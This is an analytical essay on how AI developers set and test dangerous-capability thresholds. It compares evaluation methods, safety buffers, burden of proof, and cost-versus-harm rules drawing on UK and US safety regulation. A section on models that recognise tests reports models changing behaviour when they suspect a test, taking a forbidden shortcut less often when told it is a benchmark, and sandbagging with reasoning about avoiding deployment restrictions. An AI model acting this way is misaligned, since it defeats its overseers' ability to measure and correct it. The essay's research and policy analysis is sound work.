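The simplest cause is a small number of attempts. A model that can complete a simulated cyberattack 10 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. Anterola and colleagues' cyber trigger would then miss the model, even though it requires only one completion.

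Scoring rules also affect strictness, and they can differ between domains within one company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests of a coding model released in February 2026. In the cyber tests, which use simulated networks, the model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. In a test of AI research ability, which uses problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, OpenAI scores single attempts. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81 percent of the cyber scenarios but score 10 percent on the research problems.

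The difference is partly justified, because an attacker can keep trying while a researcher wants reliable help. But a research assistant that solves a day-long problem one time in ten could also be valuable if its answers are easy to check. OpenAI could compensate by lowering the pass mark for the research test. That test has only 20 problems, though, so a model could fail all of them and still have a true success rate of up to about 14 percent.

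Testers also have to get a model to show what it can do, which researchers call elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated the model's abilities was low. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often disobeyed its instructions by giving up or asking for hints, and Irregular had to restart it. Less persistent testers would have recorded those runs as failures. Small computing budgets can also hide a model's abilities. In the simulated network attack, models kept improving when testers let them run longer.

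OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the capability users may eventually get from a model. It tries to match the methods of a capable attacker, including retraining the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. A company that did this only in cyber would have a stricter cyber threshold than it appeared to have.

Refusals are a particular problem in biology, because companies train models not to answer dangerous questions. In one of OpenAI's biological tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to answer 30 percent of the time. If such a model got 80 percent of the remaining questions right, it would score 56 percent with refusals counted as failures and 86 percent with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which acts as a small extra buffer.

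Faulty tests can make a model look less or more capable than it is. AISI accidentally set up one cyber test so that no model could solve it, so failing that test is not evidence of low ability. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of OpenAI's scenarios by finding secrets that a logging service had exposed by mistake. After OpenAI fixed the problem, the model solved one scenario in the intended way and failed the other. The original passes may not have overstated its ability, because OpenAI considers both shortcuts realistic. Models more clearly look too capable on OpenAI's simulated networks because these have no active defenders and contain less distracting clutter than real ones.

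A test becomes saturated when the leading models all do so well that it can no longer separate them. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on high school and college hacking challenges and now uses only professional ones. A saturated test can show neither that a new model is more dangerous than the last one nor that it is safe. A company relying on such a test will act too late if it waits for proof of danger, and may act too early if it acts whenever it can't rule danger out.

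### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that the model considered that it might be in a test in 96 percent of the episodes of one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

That figure doesn't show how often the suspicion affected what the model did. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring this. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity looked for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. They found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives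 little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but a developer who ran only the labeled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's unlabeled rate by a factor of about five.

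Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

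These findings are about how models choose to behave, so they matter most for thresholds such as Anthropic's for sabotage. Tests of hacking or biology measure ability, and a model's awareness of being tested distorts them only if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

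Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. In some cases, the model's written reasoning was about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. If models sandbag on biology questions but not on hacking tasks, the biological threshold becomes more lenient without anyone changing it. OpenAI's policy is to find a way around sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability, but it can do either only if it notices the sandbagging.

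### The buffers companies have used

Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, warning tests were supposed to go off while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. In the example that Anthropic now uses to define normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a sixfold buffer would leave about ten months to prepare safeguards. At twice that pace, it would leave about five months.

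In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed the tests in one unnamed domain to establish this buffer. Its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. For at least a year, readers of the policy would have believed that every domain had the same sixfold buffer, although nobody knew the size of the buffer in one of them.

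Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, so that its staff would not have to rush. If a model crosses a threshold just after one round of tests, the company may not notice until the next. If harm doubles every four months, it can grow 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. More careful tests could make up for this, but only if they catch abilities that hurried tests would have missed for several months.

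Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses alert thresholds, which are results on early warning tests that indicate a model might reach a capability threshold before the next round of testing. The size of the safety buffer therefore depends on the testing schedule and the expected speed of progress. The buffer doesn't automatically correct for a test that misses abilities, so the company would have to allow for that separately in each domain.

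OpenAI sets indicative thresholds, which are test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. For one biological test, the indicative threshold is 36.4 percent, the 80th percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. This shows how a model compares with experts, but not how much harm it could do or how early the warning would come before it reaches the capability threshold. With so few experts, replacing two or three could move the indicative threshold noticeably. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the scores along with other evidence and can ask for more tests. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

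None of these companies has published a buffer for each domain based on the measured error of its tests. A developer could estimate this error by retesting older models with newer methods and more computing power. If a retest shows that a model from eight months ago had already crossed the threshold, the original test was at least eight months late. Retesting in every domain would show which buffers were too small, but it couldn't reveal abilities that the newer methods also miss.

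For automated AI research, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. These would act as a buffer, but Anthropic has not yet added any. It also says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether any buffer is large enough.

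### The burden of proof

A company can also create a buffer by adding safeguards unless it has shown that a model stays below a threshold, instead of waiting until it has shown that the model crosses it.

METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic (1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8) shows how much the burden of proof matters when the threshold is 2. If the company had to rule out a crossing, the threshold would apply once the top of the interval reached 2. With an interval of the same proportions, that would happen at an estimate of about 1.4. If the company had to prove a crossing, the threshold would not apply until the bottom of the interval reached 2, at an estimate of about 2.5.

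Requiring developers to rule out a crossing automatically makes the buffer larger where the test is less precise. It also gives them a reason to improve their tests, since a better test means fewer unnecessary safeguards. But if the test is very poor, almost any model will trigger the threshold, and developers may be tempted to declare a danger ruled out on weak evidence.

Companies adopted this standard first for biology, in the 2025 releases that Bengio and colleagues describe. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May and added stronger biological safeguards, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in August.

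OpenAI was slower to apply High safeguards as a precaution in cyber. In September 2025, it treated GPT-5-Codex as High in biology but judged it below High in cyber. In November, OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable in cyber and expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future," but kept this model below High. It reached the same conclusion about the model's successor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI first applied the High safeguards in cyber in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

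This could be the same standard applied to different facts, if the earlier models were clearly too weak. OpenAI's published results make that doubtful for GPT-5.2-Codex. The company required a model to pass three cyber tests before it would consider a High rating, and it says this model fell short on consistency. On OpenAI's consistency test, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, the gap is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.3-Codex had a much clearer lead in the simulated networks, where it passed 80 percent of the scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 53 percent. The evidence for raising GPT-5.3-Codex's rating was therefore stronger than the evidence for ruling out that GPT-5.2-Codex had already reached High.

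Requiring a model to pass every test before treating it as dangerous makes a dangerous model easier to miss. If each of three independent tests would catch such a model 80 percent of the time, all three would catch it only 51 percent of the time. OpenAI does not seem to have required this in biology, where it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though the model scored below the median expert on a laboratory troubleshooting test. OpenAI doesn't present that expert score as a pass mark, but the comparison suggests that a weak result counted for less in biology than in cyber.

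The label can hide how sure a company is that a model has reached a given level. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits" High in cyber, as Fortune (2026) reported. By August 2026, OpenAI was applying the precautionary standard at its highest cyber level too, with Astra.

In February 2026, OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI research for GPT-5.3-Codex, based on the 20-problem test and another that asks a model to reproduce changes to OpenAI's own code. The new model did about as well as its predecessor on the code test and slightly worse on the 20-problem test. OpenAI may well have been right, but 20 problems provide little evidence for ruling out High.

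Also in February 2026, Anthropic decided, with less confidence than for earlier models, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. It thus took a middle course, adding a precaution without changing the model's classification, whereas it had applied the full set of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 for biology.

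The wording of Anthropic's current policy also sets different burdens of proof. The sabotage threshold applies if it is "plausible" that a model could carry out the sabotage. For the AI research threshold to apply, Anthropic must determine that one of two conditions is met, although it need only be plausible that automation caused much of any acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cited METR's estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the AI research threshold. He accepted Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached its second biological threshold, which covers novel weapons, but wanted to know what result would have changed it. METR's reviewers thought in the summer that a crossing of the AI research threshold was plausible. Under the standard that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 in biology, that view would probably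 have been enough to apply the safeguards.

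## Equal expected harm or equal cost per unit of risk removed

A developer could set thresholds so that expected harm is the same at each one (the equal-harm rule), or so that preventing one more dollar of harm costs the same in every domain (the equal-cost rule). Even with perfect tests and reliable estimates of harm, the developer would have to choose between these rules. They usually conflict because safeguards are cheaper or work better in some domains than in others.

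### Two ways to set a trigger

For the equal-harm rule, the developer only has to choose a figure, such as $50 million a year. For the equal-cost rule, it has to look at the safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs C a year and removes a share e of the expected harm H. It prevents e × H of harm, so it pays for itself when:

e × H > C, or H > C ÷ e

Another example uses the invented domains of railway sabotage and crop disease, with new numbers. A railway filter costs $10 million a year and removes 80 percent of the harm. A crop filter costs $100 million, mostly because it turns away plant scientists, and removes only 50 percent.

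- Railway signals: $10 million ÷ 0.8 = $12.5 million
- Crop disease: $100 million ÷ 0.5 = $200 million

The equal-cost rule therefore allows 16 times as much crop harm as railway harm before it requires a filter. With a shared trigger of $50 million, the developer would add the railway filter too late, since it is worth its price once harm reaches $12.5 million, and the crop filter too early, spending $100 million to prevent $25 million of harm.

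### Dividing the harm that remains

Developers can strengthen most safeguards by degrees, adding filters, identity checks and monitoring, and each addition usually removes less harm than the one before. Suppose crop disease and railway sabotage each start at $5 billion of expected harm a year. Each halving of the harm costs $100 million for crop disease and $10 million for railway sabotage.

Cutting expected harm from $5 billion to $1 billion takes about 2.32 halvings, which costs $232 million in one domain and $23 million in the other. The developer could reach the same total harm for less money by accepting more harm from crops and less from the other domain.

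| | Crop harm left | Railway harm left | Total harm left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harm | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $255 million |
| Equal cost, same total harm | $1.82 billion | $0.18 billion | $2 billion | $194 million |
| Equal cost, same budget | $1.23 billion | $0.12 billion | $1.36 billion | $255 million |

When $1 billion of harm remains in each domain, removing another dollar of it costs about 14 cents for crops but only 1.4 cents for railways. The developer can let through one more dollar of crop harm, remove one more dollar of railway harm, and save nearly 13 cents with no change in the total. It can keep making this trade until the next dollar costs the same in both domains, about 8 cents. With k for the cost of a halving and R for the harm that remains, that happens when:

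k(crops) ÷ R(crops) = k(railways) ÷ R(railways)

A halving costs ten times as much for crops, so the cheapest plan leaves ten times as much crop harm.

The equal-cost rule divides up the harm but doesn't determine how much is acceptable in total, so a developer could follow it and still be far too lenient in every domain. The $2 billion in the example was arbitrary. If the developer valued a dollar of harm the same as a dollar of cost, it would keep reducing harm until removing another dollar of it cost a dollar. That would leave about $144 million of crop harm and $14 million of railway harm, at a cost of nearly $600 million.

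### The case for equal harm

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a similar choice. One approach it discusses, which it calls equity-based, starts from the premise that "all individuals have unconditional rights to certain levels of protection." In practice, regulators using this approach often limit the risk that any person may face, whatever the benefits. Applied to AI, it means that people who would go hungry after an attack on crops shouldn't get less protection because the filter is inconvenient for plant scientists.

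This appealing argument supports a limit for each person more directly than a limit for each domain. A tolerance of 70 deaths a year, spread evenly over everyone alive, gives each person an annual risk of about 1 in 114 million. If the same 70 deaths fell on a town of 70,000 people, each resident's risk would be 1 in 1,000. Two domains with equal expected harm could therefore expose individuals to very different risks. A person's total risk also depends on how many domains there are.

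A stronger argument for the equal-harm rule is that it is easier to audit. An outsider needs one published limit and an estimate of the harm, whereas the equal-cost rule also requires the price and effectiveness of every safeguard, which the developer knows best. Anterola and colleagues warn that when outsiders can't compare or audit thresholds, a company can justify a fast release while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to relax their own thresholds. Their argument is for common minimums across companies, but a company could use the same excuse in a single domain by saying that its safeguards there were unusually expensive.

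The equal-harm rule also gives developers a better reason to invent cheaper safeguards. Suppose a developer cuts the cost of running the crop filter from $100 million to $50 million. Under the equal-cost rule, the filter's trigger falls from $200 million of harm to $100 million, so a developer with $150 million of crop harm, which didn't need the filter before, must now pay for it. Under an equal-harm rule with the trigger fixed at $50 million, the same invention would halve that developer's bill.

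### The case for equal cost

The main argument for the equal-cost rule is that it prevents more harm with the same resources. In the example, a developer that spends $255 million under the equal-harm rule leaves an extra $640 million of harm a year. The people who suffer that harm could reasonably object that equality between domains does nothing for them. Government safety rules have the same problem, since their cost per life saved varies widely.

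This weakens Koessler and colleagues' argument that a shared risk tolerance helps a company allocate its safety resources consistently. When each domain has $1 billion of harm left, the outcomes are consistent, but another $1 million prevents about $7 million of crop harm or $69 million of railway harm. The company could therefore prevent more harm by moving some of its spending from crops to railways.

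Britain's Health and Safety Executive is stricter where reducing risk costs less. It treats a yearly risk of death above 100 in a million as unacceptable for members of the public, but advises against most new housing near major chemical plants if a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million. Its reason is that refusing permission for planned houses costs relatively little, while making existing developments safer can be expensive. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might set a stricter threshold for a capability that its customers don't yet depend on.

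HSE also says that a regulator that enforces equal limits may base its decisions on unrealistic worst cases and spend too much for the benefit, while one that only compares costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk. If crop safeguards were expensive enough, the equal-cost rule would allow any amount of crop disease.

### When the costs are uncertain

A developer doesn't need exact costs to benefit from the equal-cost rule. Suppose it thinks that halving crop harm costs $100 million, but the true figure is $50 million. Following the rule, it would leave $1.82 billion of crop harm and $0.18 billion of railway harm, at an actual cost of $121 million. The cheapest way to leave the same total would cost $118 million, and leaving $1 billion of each would cost $139 million.

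Being wrong about which domain is cheaper to protect is much worse. If crops were cheaper to protect than railways, the same plan would cost $493 million, nearly twice as much as leaving equal harm in both. If the developer has no idea which domain is cheaper to protect, its best guess is that they cost the same, and the equal-cost rule then also leads to equal harm. Equal harm is therefore a sensible starting point, and developers could depart from it as they learn what safeguards cost.

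Both rules still require an estimate of harm, and forecasts of a major disease outbreak vary 200-fold, much more than the sixteenfold gap between the triggers in the example.

### Counting lost benefits

A safeguard's running costs may be small compared with what legitimate users lose. HSE counts the loss of things people value, such as convenience and choice, among the costs of a safety measure. If the $10 million railway filter also blocked useful engineering work worth $90 million, its full cost would be $100 million and its trigger would rise from $12.5 million to $125 million. Under the equal-harm rule, this loss would not affect the trigger.

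The choice of rule could determine who gets access to a model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $39.3 billion of cyber harm a year if any customer could use it with safety filters, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers could. A developer that tolerated at most $1 billion of harm a year would have to choose vetting over filters, whatever the cost. Under the equal-cost rule, it would choose vetting only if the extra cost, including lost benefits, was below about $39 billion a year.

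The lost benefits could be large, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other common crimes. Writing a phishing message takes ordinary writing skills that honest customers also want, so a developer may be unable to restrict those skills without restricting much of the model. Any estimate of the lost benefits would be a guess, so a company that wanted to avoid vetting could give a figure high enough to justify avoiding it without saying anything clearly false.

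### Who pays and who is at risk

The developer and its users pay for safeguards, but an attack often harms other people. Suppose the developer expects to bear 1 percent of any harm, through lawsuits and lost business. If it weighs only its own losses against the cost of safeguards, its railway trigger rises from $12.5 million to $1.25 billion and its crop trigger from $200 million to $20 billion. The gap between the triggers would also widen if crop victims found it harder to sue than railway victims did. A developer using the equal-cost rule must therefore count harm to everyone, which is a good reason to supervise its calculation.

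Companies also differ in what they can afford. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation doesn't consider whether a company can afford a safety measure, and it holds companies of all sizes to the same standard. Without a similar rule for AI, a struggling developer could claim that a filter was too expensive and release a more dangerous model than a rich competitor would.

### Safeguards that affect several domains

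The calculations so far treat each domain separately, but one safeguard can reduce harm in several. Suppose an identity check costs $60 million a year and halves both cyber and biological harm. For either domain alone, the trigger would be $120 million of expected harm. If each domain has $70 million of expected harm, the check prevents $35 million in each. That is too little to justify the check for either domain alone, but the combined $70 million exceeds its cost.

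Once a developer has paid for the check in one domain, extending it to another may cost almost nothing, which would bring the second domain's trigger close to zero. Under the equal-cost rule, crossing the cyber threshold could therefore make a model's biological threshold stricter, even if its biological abilities hadn't changed.

Safeguards can also increase other risks. HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads people to use a more hazardous one. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for hazardous industries, counts any risk that a measure transfers to other people against the measure's benefits. A filter that stops a model from explaining software flaws hinders both attackers and the people who fix the flaws. A developer that counted only the attacks the filter prevented would overestimate e and set the trigger too low.

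### A ceiling with cost weighing below it

HSE combines the two approaches. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable," or ALARP. The upper limits come from the idea that everyone has a right to some protection, and cost matters mostly below them.

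The legal test for what is reasonably practicable comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which a company can refuse any measure that costs more than it is worth. The larger the risk, the more disproportionate the sacrifice must be before the company can refuse.

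HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* uses two deliberately extreme examples to show that spending £1 million is obviously grossly disproportionate to save five employees from bruised knees but proportionate to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The second case is less obvious if the explosion is very unlikely. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death prevented, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support the measure only if it removed at least a 1 in 150 chance of the explosion. If companies had to spend up to ten times the expected benefit, removing a 1 in 1,500 chance would be enough.

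In the AI example, suppose the ceiling is $50 million of expected harm in each domain and a developer must spend up to $3 to prevent $1 of harm. The railway trigger would fall from $12.5 million to about $4.2 million. The crop trigger would fall from $200 million to $67 million, but the ceiling would lower it further, to $50 million. If expected crop harm rose above $100 million, more than $50 million would remain even with the filter, so the developer would have to add other safeguards or withhold the model.

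In the example with $2 billion of harm left in total, a ceiling of $1.5 billion per domain would leave $1.5 billion of harm in crops and $0.5 billion in railways. This plan costs $207 million, $13 million more than the cheapest plan but $48 million less than leaving equal harm in each domain.

The ceiling has little effect in British workplaces, where HSE says its limits "rarely bite." Even in construction, about 1 in 21,000 workers died in 1999/2000, far below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. In services, the rate was about 1 in 389,000. The combined rule allowed this eighteenfold difference because it sets the same maximum risk for every industry but doesn't require equal risk below that maximum.

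For biological weapons, the ceiling might matter much more. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is estimated to be above 1 in 5,000 a year. The biosecurity forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise the chance of a major outbreak by 0.4 percentage points, or 1 in 250. That increase alone is 20 times HSE's limit, for a far worse event. HSE cautions that its limit may not suit very different kinds of risk, and the forecast covers the whole world instead of one site. Still, with a ceiling anywhere near this level, a developer would have to reduce the biological risk a great deal before cost became relevant.

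### What "grossly disproportionate" means

The combined rule is flexible, but its central term is vague. According to Nail (2025), the UK's highest court criticized the gross disproportion test in 2011 as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording." Koessler and colleagues note that critics also blame ALARP for harmful risk aversion and for stifling innovation.

HSE avoids much of this difficulty by relying on established good practice, which settles most cases without a calculation. When a technology is new and has little established good practice, companies have to compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it themselves, and AI developers would often be in this position. HSE also doesn't treat a safeguard as reasonably practicable just because a few companies have adopted it, so one careful AI developer wouldn't automatically set the standard for the rest.

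The nuclear industry shows how a vague rule can become stricter over time. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers complain that the industry has come to interpret tolerable risk too cautiously. They cite a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, although the average person receives 2.6 millisieverts from all sources. They plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry and asked a panel to clarify the levels of risk by June. At the end of September, some of the promised clarifications were more than 90 days late, according to *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026).

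US nuclear regulators want to remove the weighing altogether. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping a 50-year-old duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable." Companies would still have to meet dose limits but would no longer have to go below them where possible. This would be easier to audit, but companies could ignore even very cheap ways to reduce the risk further.

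An AI regulator could still weigh cost against harm, but less vaguely, by publishing the most a developer must spend to prevent $1 of harm. If the figure were $10 for biology and $2 for cyber, a biology safeguard would be required at one-fifth the expected harm that would trigger an equally expensive and effective cyber safeguard. Outsiders could then see the difference and ask the regulator to justify it.

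## What government safety rules cost per life saved

US government agencies have estimated the costs and benefits of many safety rules, often using decades of accident and disease records, so they are much better placed than AI developers to be equally strict about different dangers. Several researchers have compared the rules' cost per life saved and found differences of a thousandfold or more. Critics have shown that some of these figures are unreliable. Even the reliable ones are easy to misread, because an agency applying a single standard can adopt both cheap and expensive rules.

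### The comparisons

The best-known table of costs per life saved comes from *A Review of the Record* (1986) by John Morrall, an economist at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Morrall compared 44 federal rules, of which agencies had issued 26, were still considering ten and had rejected eight. He started from the agencies' own estimates but lowered benefits he thought they had exaggerated. For example, when an agency assumed that a safety measure would always work, he often assumed it would work about half the time.

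These are some of the rules in his table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*:

| Rule | Status | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns in cars | Issued | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Chloroform and similar chemicals in drinking water | Issued | 322 | $300,000 |
| Asbestos at work (1972) | Issued | 396 | $7.4 million |
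| Asbestos at work (1986) | Issued | 75 | $89.3 million |
| Ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed | Issued | 68 | $132 million |
| Benzene from maleic anhydride plants | Rejected | 0.03 | $820 million |
| Formaldehyde at work | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

Among the issued rules, the most expensive cost 1,320 times as much per life saved as the cheapest. Excluding rejected rules, the median cost per life saved was $500,000 for rules against accidents and $37.6 million for rules against cancer.

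Tengs, Graham and colleagues covered a much wider range of measures in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They collected 587 measures from published economic analyses, including vaccinations and advice to quit smoking as well as regulations, and revised the figures where necessary to make them comparable. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost billions of dollars per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

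In 1996, Tengs and Graham published a follow-up on 185 of the measures. According to Heinzerling's *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), they calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would save 60,200 more lives a year. Alternatively, the country could save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder."

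### Lives, years of life and discounting

Morrall calculated the cost per life saved, while Tengs and colleagues calculated the cost per year of life saved, and the two figures can be very different. In a later summary published by the think tank NCPA, Tengs gives the example of controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants, which costs $2.8 million a year and saves at most one life a decade. That works out to at least $28 million per life, while Tengs's figure is $5.4 million per year of life.

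These researchers also discounted future benefits, giving them less weight the later they came. Morrall used a rate of 10 percent a year, and Tengs and Graham used 5 percent. The next table shows how a 5 percent rate affects two invented rules, each of which costs $4.2 million per life saved.

| | Prevents a fatal crash now | Prevents a cancer death in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life saved | 42 | 10 |
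| Cost per life | $4.2 million | $4.2 million |
| Cost per year of life, not discounted | $100,000 | $420,000 |
| Cost per year of life, discounted | $240,000 | $1.4 million |

The two rules cost the same per life, but the cancer rule looks six times as expensive per discounted year.

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects both to counting years of life and to discounting. Counting years gives less weight to people who are old or sick. At a 5 percent discount rate, preventing a death from cancer 30 years from now counts as saving less than a quarter of a life. Tengs replies that without discounting, it would always look better to invest the money and save more lives later, so nobody would ever save any now. Heinzerling answers that saving lives may also become more expensive, and that later spending can't prevent deaths from today's pollution. Donohue's *Why we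 should discount the views of those who discount discounting* defends discounting.

The choice of discount rate would matter less for most AI misuse than it does for cancer. If a biological weapon took five years to develop, discounting at 5 percent a year would reduce the weight given to its harm by only 22 percent. The rate would matter far more to someone who counted the future generations who would never be born if humans went extinct.

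### The dispute over the figures

Many of the most expensive rules never took effect. The most expensive measure in the 1995 study, at $99 billion per year of life saved, was a control on chloroform from paper mills. Heinzerling found that no agency had ever proposed it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study.

Listing unimplemented measures does no harm, but Tengs and Graham also reallocated money from them. Tengs said they had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures, so they must have treated at least 59 of the 79 unimplemented environmental measures as partly in effect. She said experts had told them that companies might take some of these steps voluntarily. Heinzerling finds this implausible for such expensive measures. If she is right, some of the money they reallocated to save more lives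 wasn't being spent.

The 1995 study also included more than one estimate for some measures. For controlling arsenic at glass plants, it listed both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. Since estimates for the same measure could differ 22-fold, a gap of that size between two different measures may reflect differences between the analysts more than differences between the dangers.

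Richard Parker, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, reviewed several of these studies and argues in *Grading the Government* that they rely on undisclosed data and hide large uncertainties. In an article for the Center for American Progress, he points out that two of the 185 measures account for two-thirds of the 60,000 lives, and nine account for 95 percent. Heinzerling adds that more than half of the gain came from medicine, and less than 2 percent from moving money within EPA. The 60,200 figure therefore mainly reflects a few underused measures. Tengs herself says the studies did not analyze the output of the regulatory system.

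Parker also objects that the studies leave out some benefits. The economist Robert Hahn did not count most benefits that lacked a dollar estimate, and he gave 41 of the 136 major rules in his database a benefit of zero, including one that protects 3.9 million farm workers from acute pesticide poisoning. The same method would give zero benefit to a safeguard against runaway AI research, because nobody has a usable estimate of the harm it would prevent.

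Parker objects that Morrall revised the agencies' estimates, sometimes by orders of magnitude and almost always in the direction that made rules look worse, without naming the studies he relied on. In *Saving Lives*, Morrall (2003) replied that most of the specific criticism rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He also published a new comparison of 76 rules from 1967 to 2001, all of which agencies had issued. The cost per life saved still varied widely, and rules against accidents and heart disease were still more cost-effective than rules against cancer.

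The 1986 table gives some idea of how much each objection matters. Excluding the proposed and rejected rules removes the $72 billion figure and cuts the ratio between the most and least expensive rules from 720,000 to 1,320. But it hardly changes the gap between cancer rules and accident rules. The median issued cancer rule cost about $27 million per life saved, still 54 times as much as the median issued accident rule.

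Discounting could explain much of that gap. At Morrall's 10 percent discount rate, a death prevented in 20 years counts as about a seventh of a death prevented now, and one prevented in 30 years as about a seventeenth. If the cancer rules took 20 to 30 years to prevent deaths and the accident rules prevented them at once, the gap without discounting would be only three- to eightfold. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, says that discounting can raise the cost per life of toxin controls by several orders of magnitude, but at 10 percent, even a hundredfold increase would require a delay of about 48 years.

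Discounting explains less of the variation in cost among rules for the same kind of danger. The 1986 asbestos rule cost 12 times as much per life saved as the 1972 rule, although the same agency issued both to protect workers from the same substance. The earlier rule had probably already required the cheapest precautions.

Hahn and colleagues examined 24 rules in 2000 and found that only nine cost less than $5 million per life saved, according to *A New Executive Order for Improving Federal Regulation*. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) estimates that a rule would probably cause more deaths than it prevented if it cost more than about $99 million per life saved, because people would have less money to spend on their own health and safety.

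### Why an expensive rule isn't always a stricter one

If an agency adopts every rule that costs less than $50 million per life saved, it is applying one standard, even though some of its rules may cost $100,000 per life and others $49 million. To show that the agency is inconsistent, a critic has to find that it rejected a way to save lives that was cheaper than one it adopted elsewhere.

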